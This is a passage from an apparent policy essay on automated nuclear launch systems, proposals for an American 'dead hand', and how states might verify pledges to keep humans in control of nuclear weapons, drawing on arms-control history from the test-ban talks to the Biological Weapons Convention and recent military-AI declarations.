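A state can therefore learn only a little from a rival's silence about automated launch. If the rival has never mentioned such a system, it is probably not using one to coerce anybody, though it might have threatened another country privately. It could still have a system like Perimeter. An announcement doesn't prove that the system exists, because the rival may be bluffing.

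A government that pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launch can't easily threaten its opponents with a machine that won't back down, at least until it withdraws the pledge. Russia has made no such pledge, so it can still make that threat. But a government could sign the pledge and still have a hidden system for automated retaliation, which is the kind closest to what a state has actually built. The pledge is therefore weaker evidence against that kind of system than against automated blackmail.

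### The argument over an American dead hand

Some analysts want the United States to automate retaliation openly. Lowther and McGiffin argue that the country has less and less time to decide how to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the US. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine's missile about 15, and an engineer they quote says a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six. They fear an enemy could destroy the American command system before the president could respond.

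They consider four solutions. The US could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, but would have to accept enormous casualties before responding. It could plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they admit is contrary to American values. It could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they had equally little time to respond and a reason to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had already approved and direct the forces to carry it out. They say the lack of time to respond matters more to them than which option the US picks.

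*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. A newly elected president would go through many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warnings faster and remind the president of the response chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, much as Soviet officials had considered doing.

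Supporters argue that automating nuclear launch would improve on the present system, in which a president who has never taken part in a nuclear exercise may have less than ten minutes to decide. Announcing the automated system might also discourage an enemy from testing American resolve. War on the Rocks traces this idea to Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically to an enemy's actions.

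*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) replied that the new weapons don't change much. Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so the US president would have more time to respond. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can threaten ports but can't reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they were also a danger during the Cold War.

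The American proposal is more vulnerable to false alarms than Perimeter, which waited for nuclear explosions. The American system would respond to weapons still in flight, so a faulty warning could be enough to start a war. Lowther and McGiffin would guard against this by having several differently designed algorithms assess the data. If the algorithms disagreed, a person would have to step in. The US already checks satellite warnings against radar, a precaution that might have caught the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

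Suppose an automated launch system requires three algorithms to agree that an attack is under way, and each mistakes 1% of unusual events for an attack. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million events. But if a tenth of each one's mistakes have a shared cause, such as a misleading sensor signal, they will be wrong together about once in a thousand. Requiring agreement also slows the response to real attacks. If each algorithm independently misses 5% of them, the three will fail to agree on about one real attack in seven, and a person will have to decide.

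O'Brien doubts that software could handle the data in a real crisis, because an enemy would feed false information to American sensors beforehand and destroy many of them once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned AI's success at Go, but a Go program is always given the exact position of every piece.

Schwartz and Horowitz describe two dangers from hacking. A terrorist group or a third country might break into the system to start a war between its enemies. Or a rival might disable the system just before attacking, in which case automation would have made US retaliation less certain.

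Computers can act too fast for anyone to correct them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a city hit by a nuclear weapon would not. Designers could let an officer veto the machine's order, but checking the warning properly would use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

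Lowther and McGiffin say their system would not give AI the authority to decide, since the president would have chosen every response in advance. But their automatic mode has the same weakness as a leader's standing order to a machine, because the software would still have to match real events to an imagined attack.

O'Brien prefers cheaper ways to ensure that somebody survives to order a launch. The US could use more mobile command posts, give submarine captains sealed letters as Britain does, or restore in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft. Schwartz and Horowitz also recommend forces that can survive a first strike, because a state confident that it can retaliate has less need for a dead hand. Such forces would do little to discourage a government that wants a dead hand for blackmail. To deter that government, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest threatening sanctions and negotiating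 a treaty against automated launch, although they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

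## Why inspection is hardest where the secrets are greatest

A treaty against automated launch would need a way to check that people still control each country's nuclear weapons. The most direct way would be to send foreign inspectors into the warning centres and command posts. Even a government that has never considered automating a launch would probably refuse, because an inspector who can see whether a general can stop a launch can also see where the general sits, which cables reach the bunker and how long each step takes. An enemy could use this information to plan a first strike.

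Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this problem explains much of why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They argue that the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, can't be the whole answer, because a state can always let its rival inspect its weapons. A full answer also has to explain why states so often don't allow this.

### Enough access, but not too much

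In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to be sure that it hasn't. An agreement between them has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The security requirement is that the inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would do better to attack, or to start arming, than to keep the agreement. The security requirement is necessary because no government can credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors saw.

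Some invented figures show how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state that cheats gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 40 if it is caught. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating pays when

10 × (1 − p) > 40 × p

This is true whenever p is below 20%, so inspectors need at least a one-in-five chance of catching a cheat, but they don't need to be nearly certain of it.

Suppose the agreement is worth 6 to the inspected state, because it saves money and makes war less likely. If the promise is about missile silos, inspectors might reach 20% by counting them, which reveals little that a rival's satellites haven't already shown. If the damage is 3, the state is still 3 better off, so it signs. If the promise is about nuclear command, reaching 20% might mean reading software and tracing communications, and the damage might be 10. The state would be 4 worse off, so it refuses, even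 if it never meant to cheat.

The two governments could also change the other numbers. If being caught meant a loss of 90 instead of 40, detection would have to reach only 10%. If halving detection also halved the access needed, the damage in the nuclear case would fall to 5, and the state could sign. Sometimes the observing state needs no inspectors because its satellites and spies are good enough. Coe and Vaynman call an agreement monitored this way a closed deal, and one that needs the inspected state's cooperation an open deal.

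Surprisingly, they find that if inspection revealed nothing except whether the state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the observing state would learn of a violation at once and could respond as it would have without an agreement. It would lose nothing by signing, and both sides would save money in the meantime.

In the model, monitors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an honest state. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number of false alarms would not change the results much, but that more would make an agreement harder to sustain. This matters for software because a harmless update can look like a violation.

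### When refusal looks like guilt

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US and other countries wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. They also needed access to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding him. The US was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the US invaded.

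Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This is harder to accept. They point out that the Iraq Survey Group established the facts at modest cost, but it did so after the invasion, when Saddam's government could no longer obstruct it.

A state may also want to hide its weakness. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have exposed shortages. The Admiralty said in 1932 that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and inspections would have shown the French how poorly prepared it was to keep that promise. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build in dockyards where spies could see them.

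American and Soviet negotiators later found a way to inspect missiles while exposing fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the US proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology and radars. It later asked for access to only one Soviet missile plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing details of other missiles made there. Soviet leaders also came to accept inspection, after deciding that their military had been resisting it more to hide incompetence than to protect its strength. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

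Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how often fear of inspection prevented an agreement, and some of these governments might have refused to disarm anyway.

The Iraqi case is still a useful warning to an observing state. Suppose 95% of governments with people in control would keep inspectors out of their nuclear command systems, and 99% of governments with an automated launch system would do the same. An observer that was 50% sure its rival had people in control should still be about 49% sure after a refusal.

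### Civilian or military, rare or everywhere

Some technologies are much easier to inspect than others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on checking limits on AI, draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that tries to explain why. They consider how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors have to look closely. If the technology is widely used, a close look also reveals much that has nothing to do with the agreement.

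They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, artillery |
| **Military version hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects: nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

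Long-range missiles moved into the best category because the superpowers changed how they built and deployed them. In 1964 the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and for its space programme. The US therefore wanted inspections to check a proposed freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union rejected them, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The US stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Coe and Vaynman give more of the credit to better spy satellites. The two explanations are compatible, because better satellites help most when missiles and space rockets are visibly different.

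By contrast, it became harder to verify that satellites were harmless. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb. By the 1980s armies and businesses depended on them, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" because of what they would disclose.

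The coastal government's drones are also in the worst category for inspection. Farmers, film crews and armies use similar machines, and inspectors who visited a factory to look for banned drones could learn how the country makes the others.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be at least as hard to inspect, because the signs of military use would be deep in the code and AI is spreading through armed forces and economies. This is a forecast, not a finding, since their cases leave out technologies that only support weapons, as AI usually does. They suggest that states limit how they behave instead of what they own, and accept that others will discover a violation only after the damage is done. That might be tolerable if a drone crosses an agreed line, but obviously not if the violation is a nuclear launch.

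### What nuclear command has to hide

By the same reasoning, nuclear technology should be easier to inspect than drones, because it has few uses and states keep it separate from other technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit civilian nuclear plants in many countries and learn little about those countries' armies. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

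An inspector in a command post may learn how to stop a state from using its nuclear weapons, whereas one in a civilian plant may learn how quickly the state could build them. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the American system for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the system's two basic principles as "always" and "never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise. A pledge of human control is mostly about "never". But from evidence that a launch requires certain people, keys and messages, an enemy could also learn what to destroy or jam to prevent one.

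Nuclear command is also becoming less separate from the rest of the armed forces. Hays says the US has to coordinate its modernisation of nuclear command with a wider programme to connect its forces, and Fujimoto and Benz note that linking the two is one of that programme's five lines of effort. An inspector who traced every AI system that feeds a nuclear warning centre could end up examining networks that direct aircraft and ships.

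Much of the American system still uses old analogue equipment, and Hays warns that the digital replacements are vulnerable to cyberattack in new ways. A government in that position might keep inspectors out for the same reason Britain did in 1932.

### Six ways to check the pledge

Full inspection is therefore very unlikely, but a state could allow much more limited checks. An article in the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The table lists six possible checks. Most are confidence-building measures, which lower suspicion without proving that a state is keeping its promise.

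| Check | What it would show | What it would reveal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged definitions | Whether both sides mean the same thing by "human control" | Almost nothing | Confidence-building |
| Described decision procedures | Which steps officially need a person | The order of the steps, perhaps their timing | Confidence-building |
| Observed exercises | That people can question and reject a machine's advice, at least in a rehearsal | Timing, staffing and layout | Confidence-building |
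| Reports of fail-safe reviews | That the state has looked for ways its safeguards could fail | Little in a summary, dangerous weaknesses in a full report | Confidence-building |
| Domestic law | That officials would break the law by handing the decision to AI | Almost nothing | Confidence-building |
| Limited technical attestations | That one component still works as agreed | Ideally a single yes or no, but also that the component exists and how to reach it | Verification, if it can be made to work |

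Exchanging definitions would be the easiest step. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) proposes a minimum meaning for the promise that the American and Chinese presidents made in Lima. Leaders and their advisers must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The two governments could compare their answers to a few awkward cases, such as whether a general's silence counts as consent. A state could lie in its answers, but the exchange would still reduce uncertainty, because most of it now comes from vague wording.

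The Vienna Document, which European and North American states agreed at the end of the Cold War, is a precedent for exchanges of this kind. It requires them to share military information, give notice of large exercises and consult when tension rises. The European Leadership Network suggests that a similar arrangement for AI could begin with voluntary statements of each country's principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and a set procedure for communicating about AI incidents.

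A government would reveal more by describing its decision procedures. It might state that two officers in different places must confirm any warning before it reaches the president, and that one of them must use data no AI has processed. Nobody abroad could confirm this directly, but a specific statement is easier to disprove than a general one, and a defector or an intercepted message could expose a lie. A rival that had found several such statements accurate would have some reason to believe the next one.

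Exercises could provide better evidence. The host might invite foreign officers to watch a drill with a false alarm slipped into it, but it would have to hide a lot. If the visitors saw that an order took 11 minutes to reach the crews, a country whose submarines could hit the host within 10 minutes would know that its missiles could arrive before the order. The host could slow the drill down or hold it in a mock command post, but the visitors would then learn less about how the real system operates. They also couldn't tell whether that system had an automatic mode that was off during the drill.

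A fail-safe review is a state's own study of how its safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use could fail. For systems that use AI, the European Leadership Network wants reviewers to check whether somebody could corrupt the data or outputs, whether responsibility is still clear, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It also wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. A published summary that reports no problems would persuade few rivals. Admitting a fault is embarrassing, so a summary that does so is more believable, and the government can protect itself by publishing only after repairing the fault.

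Domestic law avoids part of the conflict between transparency and security, because the people who check compliance serve the same country as the people they check. The draft defence bill that a US Senate committee approved in June 2026 would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had passed only in committee.

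Members of Congress with security clearances could ask for evidence that no Chinese inspector will see. China might reply that a president in a crisis would ignore the law, or that Congress could secretly be told not to investigate. Still, a secret programme that is also illegal is harder to run, since every engineer who works on it has a reason to refuse or to talk. Such a law would reassure outsiders much less in a country where no legislature or court can challenge the leader.

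Only technical attestations could amount to verification. An attestation is a hard-to-fake record that a device generates about its own state. A sealed unit on a launch console might report once a day that the approved software is running and that no launch order can pass without two human keys. The methods would resemble those for checking a drone's firing system and have the same weakness, because the state could have a second console elsewhere. A nuclear state would also worry that an enemy could use the unit to get into its launch system. Any fault would be alarming too, because if a unit stopped reporting during a crisis, the other side would have to decide whether a battery had died or someone had removed humans from the launch process.

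The first five checks would therefore do very little damage to security, but they would also have only a small chance of catching a determined cheat, probably well below the 20% in the example. They would be more useful between honest governments that are worried about each other's mistakes.

### How a better monitor can make agreement harder

Daley argues that this problem may get worse even as sensors and software get better. His example is an agreement in which the US and China would each declare in advance any very large computing run used to train an AI model. Data centres should be easier to monitor than launch software because they are big and use a lot of power, but the records that show whether a run took place could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computers, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work.

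Better analysis increases both kinds of knowledge. A state also has to consider what its rival could learn in ten years' time from data it hands over today.

Better inspection software can prevent an agreement if it increases the damage from a visit proportionally more than the chance of detection. Using the earlier figures, suppose a full visit gives inspectors a 20% chance of detecting cheating and does 5 of damage, so a state that values the agreement at 6 will accept. New software then raises the chance of detection to 30% and the damage to 10, because inspectors can deduce more from what they see. The state could restrict them to two-thirds of a visit, bringing detection back down to 20%, but the damage would still be about 6.7 and the state would refuse. If the software had raised the damage only to 7, two-thirds of a visit would have done about 4.7 of damage, leaving more room for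 agreement than before.

Daley's main concern is that fear of spying and doubts about compliance reinforce each other. A government that fears spying limits what inspectors can see, so its rival becomes less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. He thinks AI could speed up this cycle, since it helps both inspectors and the people trying to evade them.

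Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the inspection system so that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else, instead of relying on the inspectors' usual promise to ignore what they learn by accident. The inspected state could also check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley acknowledges that nobody knows whether such a system would work against a determined government, and that it couldn't control what that government's spies learn by other means.

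### Three inspections or seven

Even if the evidence improves, somebody has to decide how much is enough. In early 1963 the US and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect most underground explosions but couldn't always tell them from earthquakes, so the US wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some tremors. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three.

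Both governments had changed their positions before. According to a chronology in Time, the US suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev accepted the principle of inspections again in a letter to President Kennedy in December 1962. Better seismology may explain part of the fall from 20 to seven, but it didn't settle how many inspections were necessary. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, records that Kennedy's administration disagreed about the number.

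A calculation shows why technical experts couldn't have settled the matter. Suppose there are 30 suspicious tremors in a year (an invented number), one of them is a secret test, and an inspector who visits the right place always finds proof. Three random visits would catch the test 10% of the time, and seven would catch it about 23% of the time. If the chance of detection has to reach 20%, as in the first example, only the seven visits are enough. But if the penalty for being caught were 90 instead of 40, the chance would have to reach only 10%, and three visits would be enough. Three would also be enough at the lower penalty if the cheat needed three tests to learn anything useful, because inspectors would catch at least one of them 28% of the time. The number of visits needed therefore depended on how badly the Soviet Union would suffer if it were caught and how much it could gain from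 a single test, which were political and military judgements rather than technical ones.

The Americans looked for ways around the deadlock. According to the newspaper report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, in April 1963 the US and Britain offered Khrushchev about 30 inspections over seven years, a little over four a year. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a different arrangement in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*: 15 inspections over five years for the whole country and another 10 for the Kuril Islands. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kurils and Kamchatka, in the remote far east, where he thought there was little worth hiding. Khrushchev could say that he had allowed only three inspections a year across the Soviet Union, while the Americans could still make up to seven in a single year.

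Wiesner's plan would have put the extra access where it did the least damage to Soviet security, which is the right approach according to Coe and Vaynman's theory. But he admitted that he didn't know whether the Soviet Union wanted a ban, and if it didn't, it would not have accepted any number of inspections.

The governments settled the argument by leaving underground tests, which needed inspectors, out of the ban. In July 1963 Khrushchev indicated he would accept a treaty on those terms. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of interviews with American diplomats. Both superpowers went on testing underground.

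A human-control pledge could produce the same kind of argument. One government might want 12 observed exercises a year and another might offer two, and critics of an agreement could always describe a hidden automatic mode that observers would miss at either number. Daley expects opponents of AI agreements to present such possibilities as engineering problems when their real aim is to prevent a deal. During the test-ban talks, critics correctly pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but people disagreed about how practical this was. Daley suggests that both sides agree in advance which methods of cheating they will test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish the range of uncertainty without explaining how to cheat.

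### Narrower checks and joint trials

If inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, Coe and Vaynman's problem would disappear. Cryptographers can do something close to this on a small scale with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball, identical in every other way, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. If she gets all ten right, he can be nearly sure that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

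A state might use a proof of this kind to show that its launch software never issues an order without a human key, while keeping the software secret. It would still have to show that only that software can launch the missiles, which depends on physical equipment such as cables and bunkers and can't be proved by calculation. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but not in a full system facing a hostile state. He also points out that a proof can't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

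Another possibility is a neutral inspection body that sees everything and reports only whether the state is complying. Coe and Vaynman say that in principle this avoids the problem entirely. The IAEA does something like it for nuclear material. But both sides have to believe that the body will report violations and keep spies out. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq, which gives any nuclear-armed state a good reason to doubt that spies would be kept out.

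Governments could test some of these ideas before they negotiate. The Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, spent two decades from the 1970s developing and testing ways to monitor nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests later used them. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast to wait that long and recommends short trials that the participants can keep revising, perhaps run unofficially by scientists at first. A trial for nuclear command could use a mock command post or a retired launch console. One team would try to hide an automatic mode, another would try to find it, and a third would measure how much the searchers learned about everything else. Nobody would have to reveal a working system, and the governments would at least find out whether the loss of secrecy at 20% detection is closer to 3 or to 10.

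Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about the politics. It suggests that there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear weapons than on AI or nuclear weapons separately, partly because governments have found it fairly easy to reject letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself. It also thinks people exaggerate the danger that AI will change too quickly for any agreement to last, because the pace that matters is that of military adoption, which takes years. Because much of the technology comes from private companies, some of the methods for testing it are already public, so an agreement can refer to them without involving classified programmes.

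These arguments support the modest checks better than the intrusive ones. For example, the United States and China could agree to put any AI used in early warning through the same published tests for false alarms. Each could run the tests on its own systems, but would still have to trust the results the other reported.

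## How promises without inspection have fared

States have long made arms agreements without any way of checking them. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues tried to count these agreements. Working at a two-day research event in April 2026, they used Uppsala University's database of arms control agreements. They studied 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, a longer period than the title suggests.

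The paper sorts the agreements into four levels of oversight. At the top, an independent body such as the IAEA has access to sites and can confirm what states say. At the next level, states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. Below that, a state can raise a concern, but no binding procedure follows. The bottom level has no oversight and is the largest group, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40% of the total.

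States have made few new agreements with independent verification since the 1990s. Wan and colleagues found 17 in that decade, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, has now expired.

### What the count leaves out

These figures describe what agreements require, not whether states obeyed them. According to a heading in the study, 40% of regulated weapons have no oversight, but that figure is a share of agreements, not weapons. One agreement may cover thousands of missiles, while another covers a few gunboats on a lake.

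Even with data on compliance, comparing inspected promises with uninspected ones could be misleading, because states don't assign inspections at random. For example, they might arrange inspections for the 50 promises they are most tempted to break, and break 10 instead of the 30 they would have broken without inspectors. They might also make 50 promises that are easy to keep, arrange no inspections and break five. A researcher would find twice as many broken promises among the inspected ones, even though inspectors had prevented 20 violations.

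The levels also leave out monitoring by spies and satellites. Wan and colleagues cite the SALT agreements as an example of independent inspection, but the superpowers sent no inspectors under SALT and relied on their own satellites. Satellites may make an agreement easy to check even if it has no formal oversight.

Wan and colleagues think verified agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel vulnerable. They also say the most durable ones came when adversaries had no other way of knowing whether the other side was cheating. These explanations are somewhat at odds, since states that trusted each other would have had less need of inspectors. Two well-documented cases are a better guide to when an unverified promise will hold.

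### An arsenal inside a drug industry

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, which broke the convention, had a veto. Wan and colleagues would probably put the convention one level above the bottom, so the 40% they place at the bottom may not include the best-known failure of an unverified promise.

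The US had given up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for anyone else. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer enemies might copy them. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it. Then, in 1973 and 1974, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories that made medicines and vaccines but also developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By the 1980s the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people.

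The Soviet Union stood to gain a great deal from cheating, because if the US kept its word, Soviet forces would have a kind of weapon that nobody else had. Some who ran the Soviet programme also assumed that the Americans were cheating. The US had no way to prove that it wasn't, so even an honest promise did little to restrain the Soviet Union.

Other countries could detect very little. The same tank can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and satellite images can't show which. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Scientists who then mapped the victims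 found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. The British and American governments confronted Moscow in private. Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in 1992, and Western experts visited some civilian sites, but the Russian military never opened its own biological laboratories. The US still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

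The Soviet Union therefore hid most of a huge programme for about 15 years and suffered almost no penalty. This counts against Gubrud and Altmann's partial reliance on the hope that big weapons programmes are hard to conceal. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the US rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose American biodefence work and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe much the same conflict between inspection and secrecy.

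### Weapons their owners were glad to lose

On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles. It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for negotiations. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar pledges, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections.

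Neither government had much to gain by cheating. The American missiles and shells in Germany could reach little beyond the former East Germany, which had just become part of an allied country. The Soviet warheads were scattered across republics that were about to become independent, where somebody might steal them or a new government might keep them. By May 1992 Russia had brought the short-range warheads home from the other republics, which it would have wanted to do whatever the Americans did.

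Even so, detection was poor. The US could see some warheads being moved and paid for some of the equipment used to transport and store them, but no outsider could count those that remained. Estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 range from about 13,000 to more than 20,000. Most estimates of Russia's stock today are between 1,000 and 2,000, so the cut was very large despite the uncertainty.

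Russia has kept the promise less well as its interests have changed. Once its army was weaker than NATO's, short-range nuclear weapons looked more useful. By 2020 the US State Department was saying that Russia had not kept all of its commitments, particularly on land-based weapons. Russia had answered earlier complaints by saying that the pledges were gestures of goodwill, not obligations.

| | Biological weapons after 1972 | Short-range nuclear weapons after 1991 |
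|---|---|---|
| Who gained from cheating? | The Soviet Union, a lot | Hardly anyone at first; Russia later |
| Who could detect it? | Almost nobody, until an accident and a defector | Outsiders could see some withdrawals but not count the remaining warheads |
| What followed? | About 15 years of secret work and few penalties | Very deep cuts, then a dispute about the remainder |

The numbers from the inspection example help to explain the difference. Suppose a state that is caught loses 40, as before, but that without inspectors the chance of catching it is only 5%. Cheating then pays whenever the state would gain more than about 2.1 by getting away with it. An unverified promise will therefore survive a small temptation but not a large one. In 1991 the gain was probably below zero for both governments, since keeping the weapons was a danger to their owners, and a promise of that kind can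 hold with no chance of detection at all. (The 1994 de-targeting agreement was easy to keep for a different reason, which is that either side could reverse it in seconds.)

Wan and colleagues think military AI is more like biological weapons. Developers can build it on civilian hardware, a model made for logistics can be adapted for targeting, and major powers resist binding rules. The temptation to break a pledge may be even stronger for autonomous weapons, because armies have found drones far more useful than biological weapons. But drones that choose their own targets leave wreckage and witnesses once they are used in combat, whereas an unused stock of anthrax can stay secret.

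A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch is closer to the 1991 case, because a mistaken launch would hurt both sides. But Russia's short-range weapons show that such a shared interest can fade.

### The Political Declaration

The main American promise about military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US announced in The Hague in February 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) described it as non-binding principles that drew on the Pentagon's existing policies. The United States says the declaration's ten measures apply to the full range of military AI, not just weapons. Governments that endorse it say they will, among other things, review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout their service and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.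 By late 2024 nearly sixty states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* called the declaration's commitments among the weakest any state had proposed. The declaration is weak evidence of American restraint, because the US mostly promised to do what its own rules already required. It asks more of a country whose military had no such rules, and that country's neighbours may be a little safer from accidents as a result.

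The US defended the declaration's breadth because, according to Breaking Defense, it feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that complied, while missing the dangers of bad algorithms outside weapons. This is reasonable, since a faulty program in an intelligence office can also get people killed. But none of the ten measures lets one state check another, so a rival learns only what each government chooses to publish.

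### Fewer signatures at the third summit

The Hague also hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit has ended with a non-binding text, separate from the American declaration.

| Summit | Support for the text | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Signed | Signed |
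| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Signed | Declined |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | Declined | Declined |

Russia has signed none of these pledges. The Russian Federation (2026) calls the summits "destructive" and says a narrow group of countries is using them to write rules that it will impose on everyone else. It also asks who decides, and by what criteria, whether a use of AI is "responsible".

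The texts became more specific as the big military powers dropped out. The Hague's was a general call to action that would have been hard to violate. The Seoul and A Coruña texts had more detail about what governments should do, which gives a government that takes its signature seriously more reason to hesitate. Fewer states may therefore have signed at A Coruña because some had begun to see the promises as meaningful. The drop may also only reflect changes of government, since the US had a different president when it declined to sign in 2026 than when it signed in 2023 and 2024.

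### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

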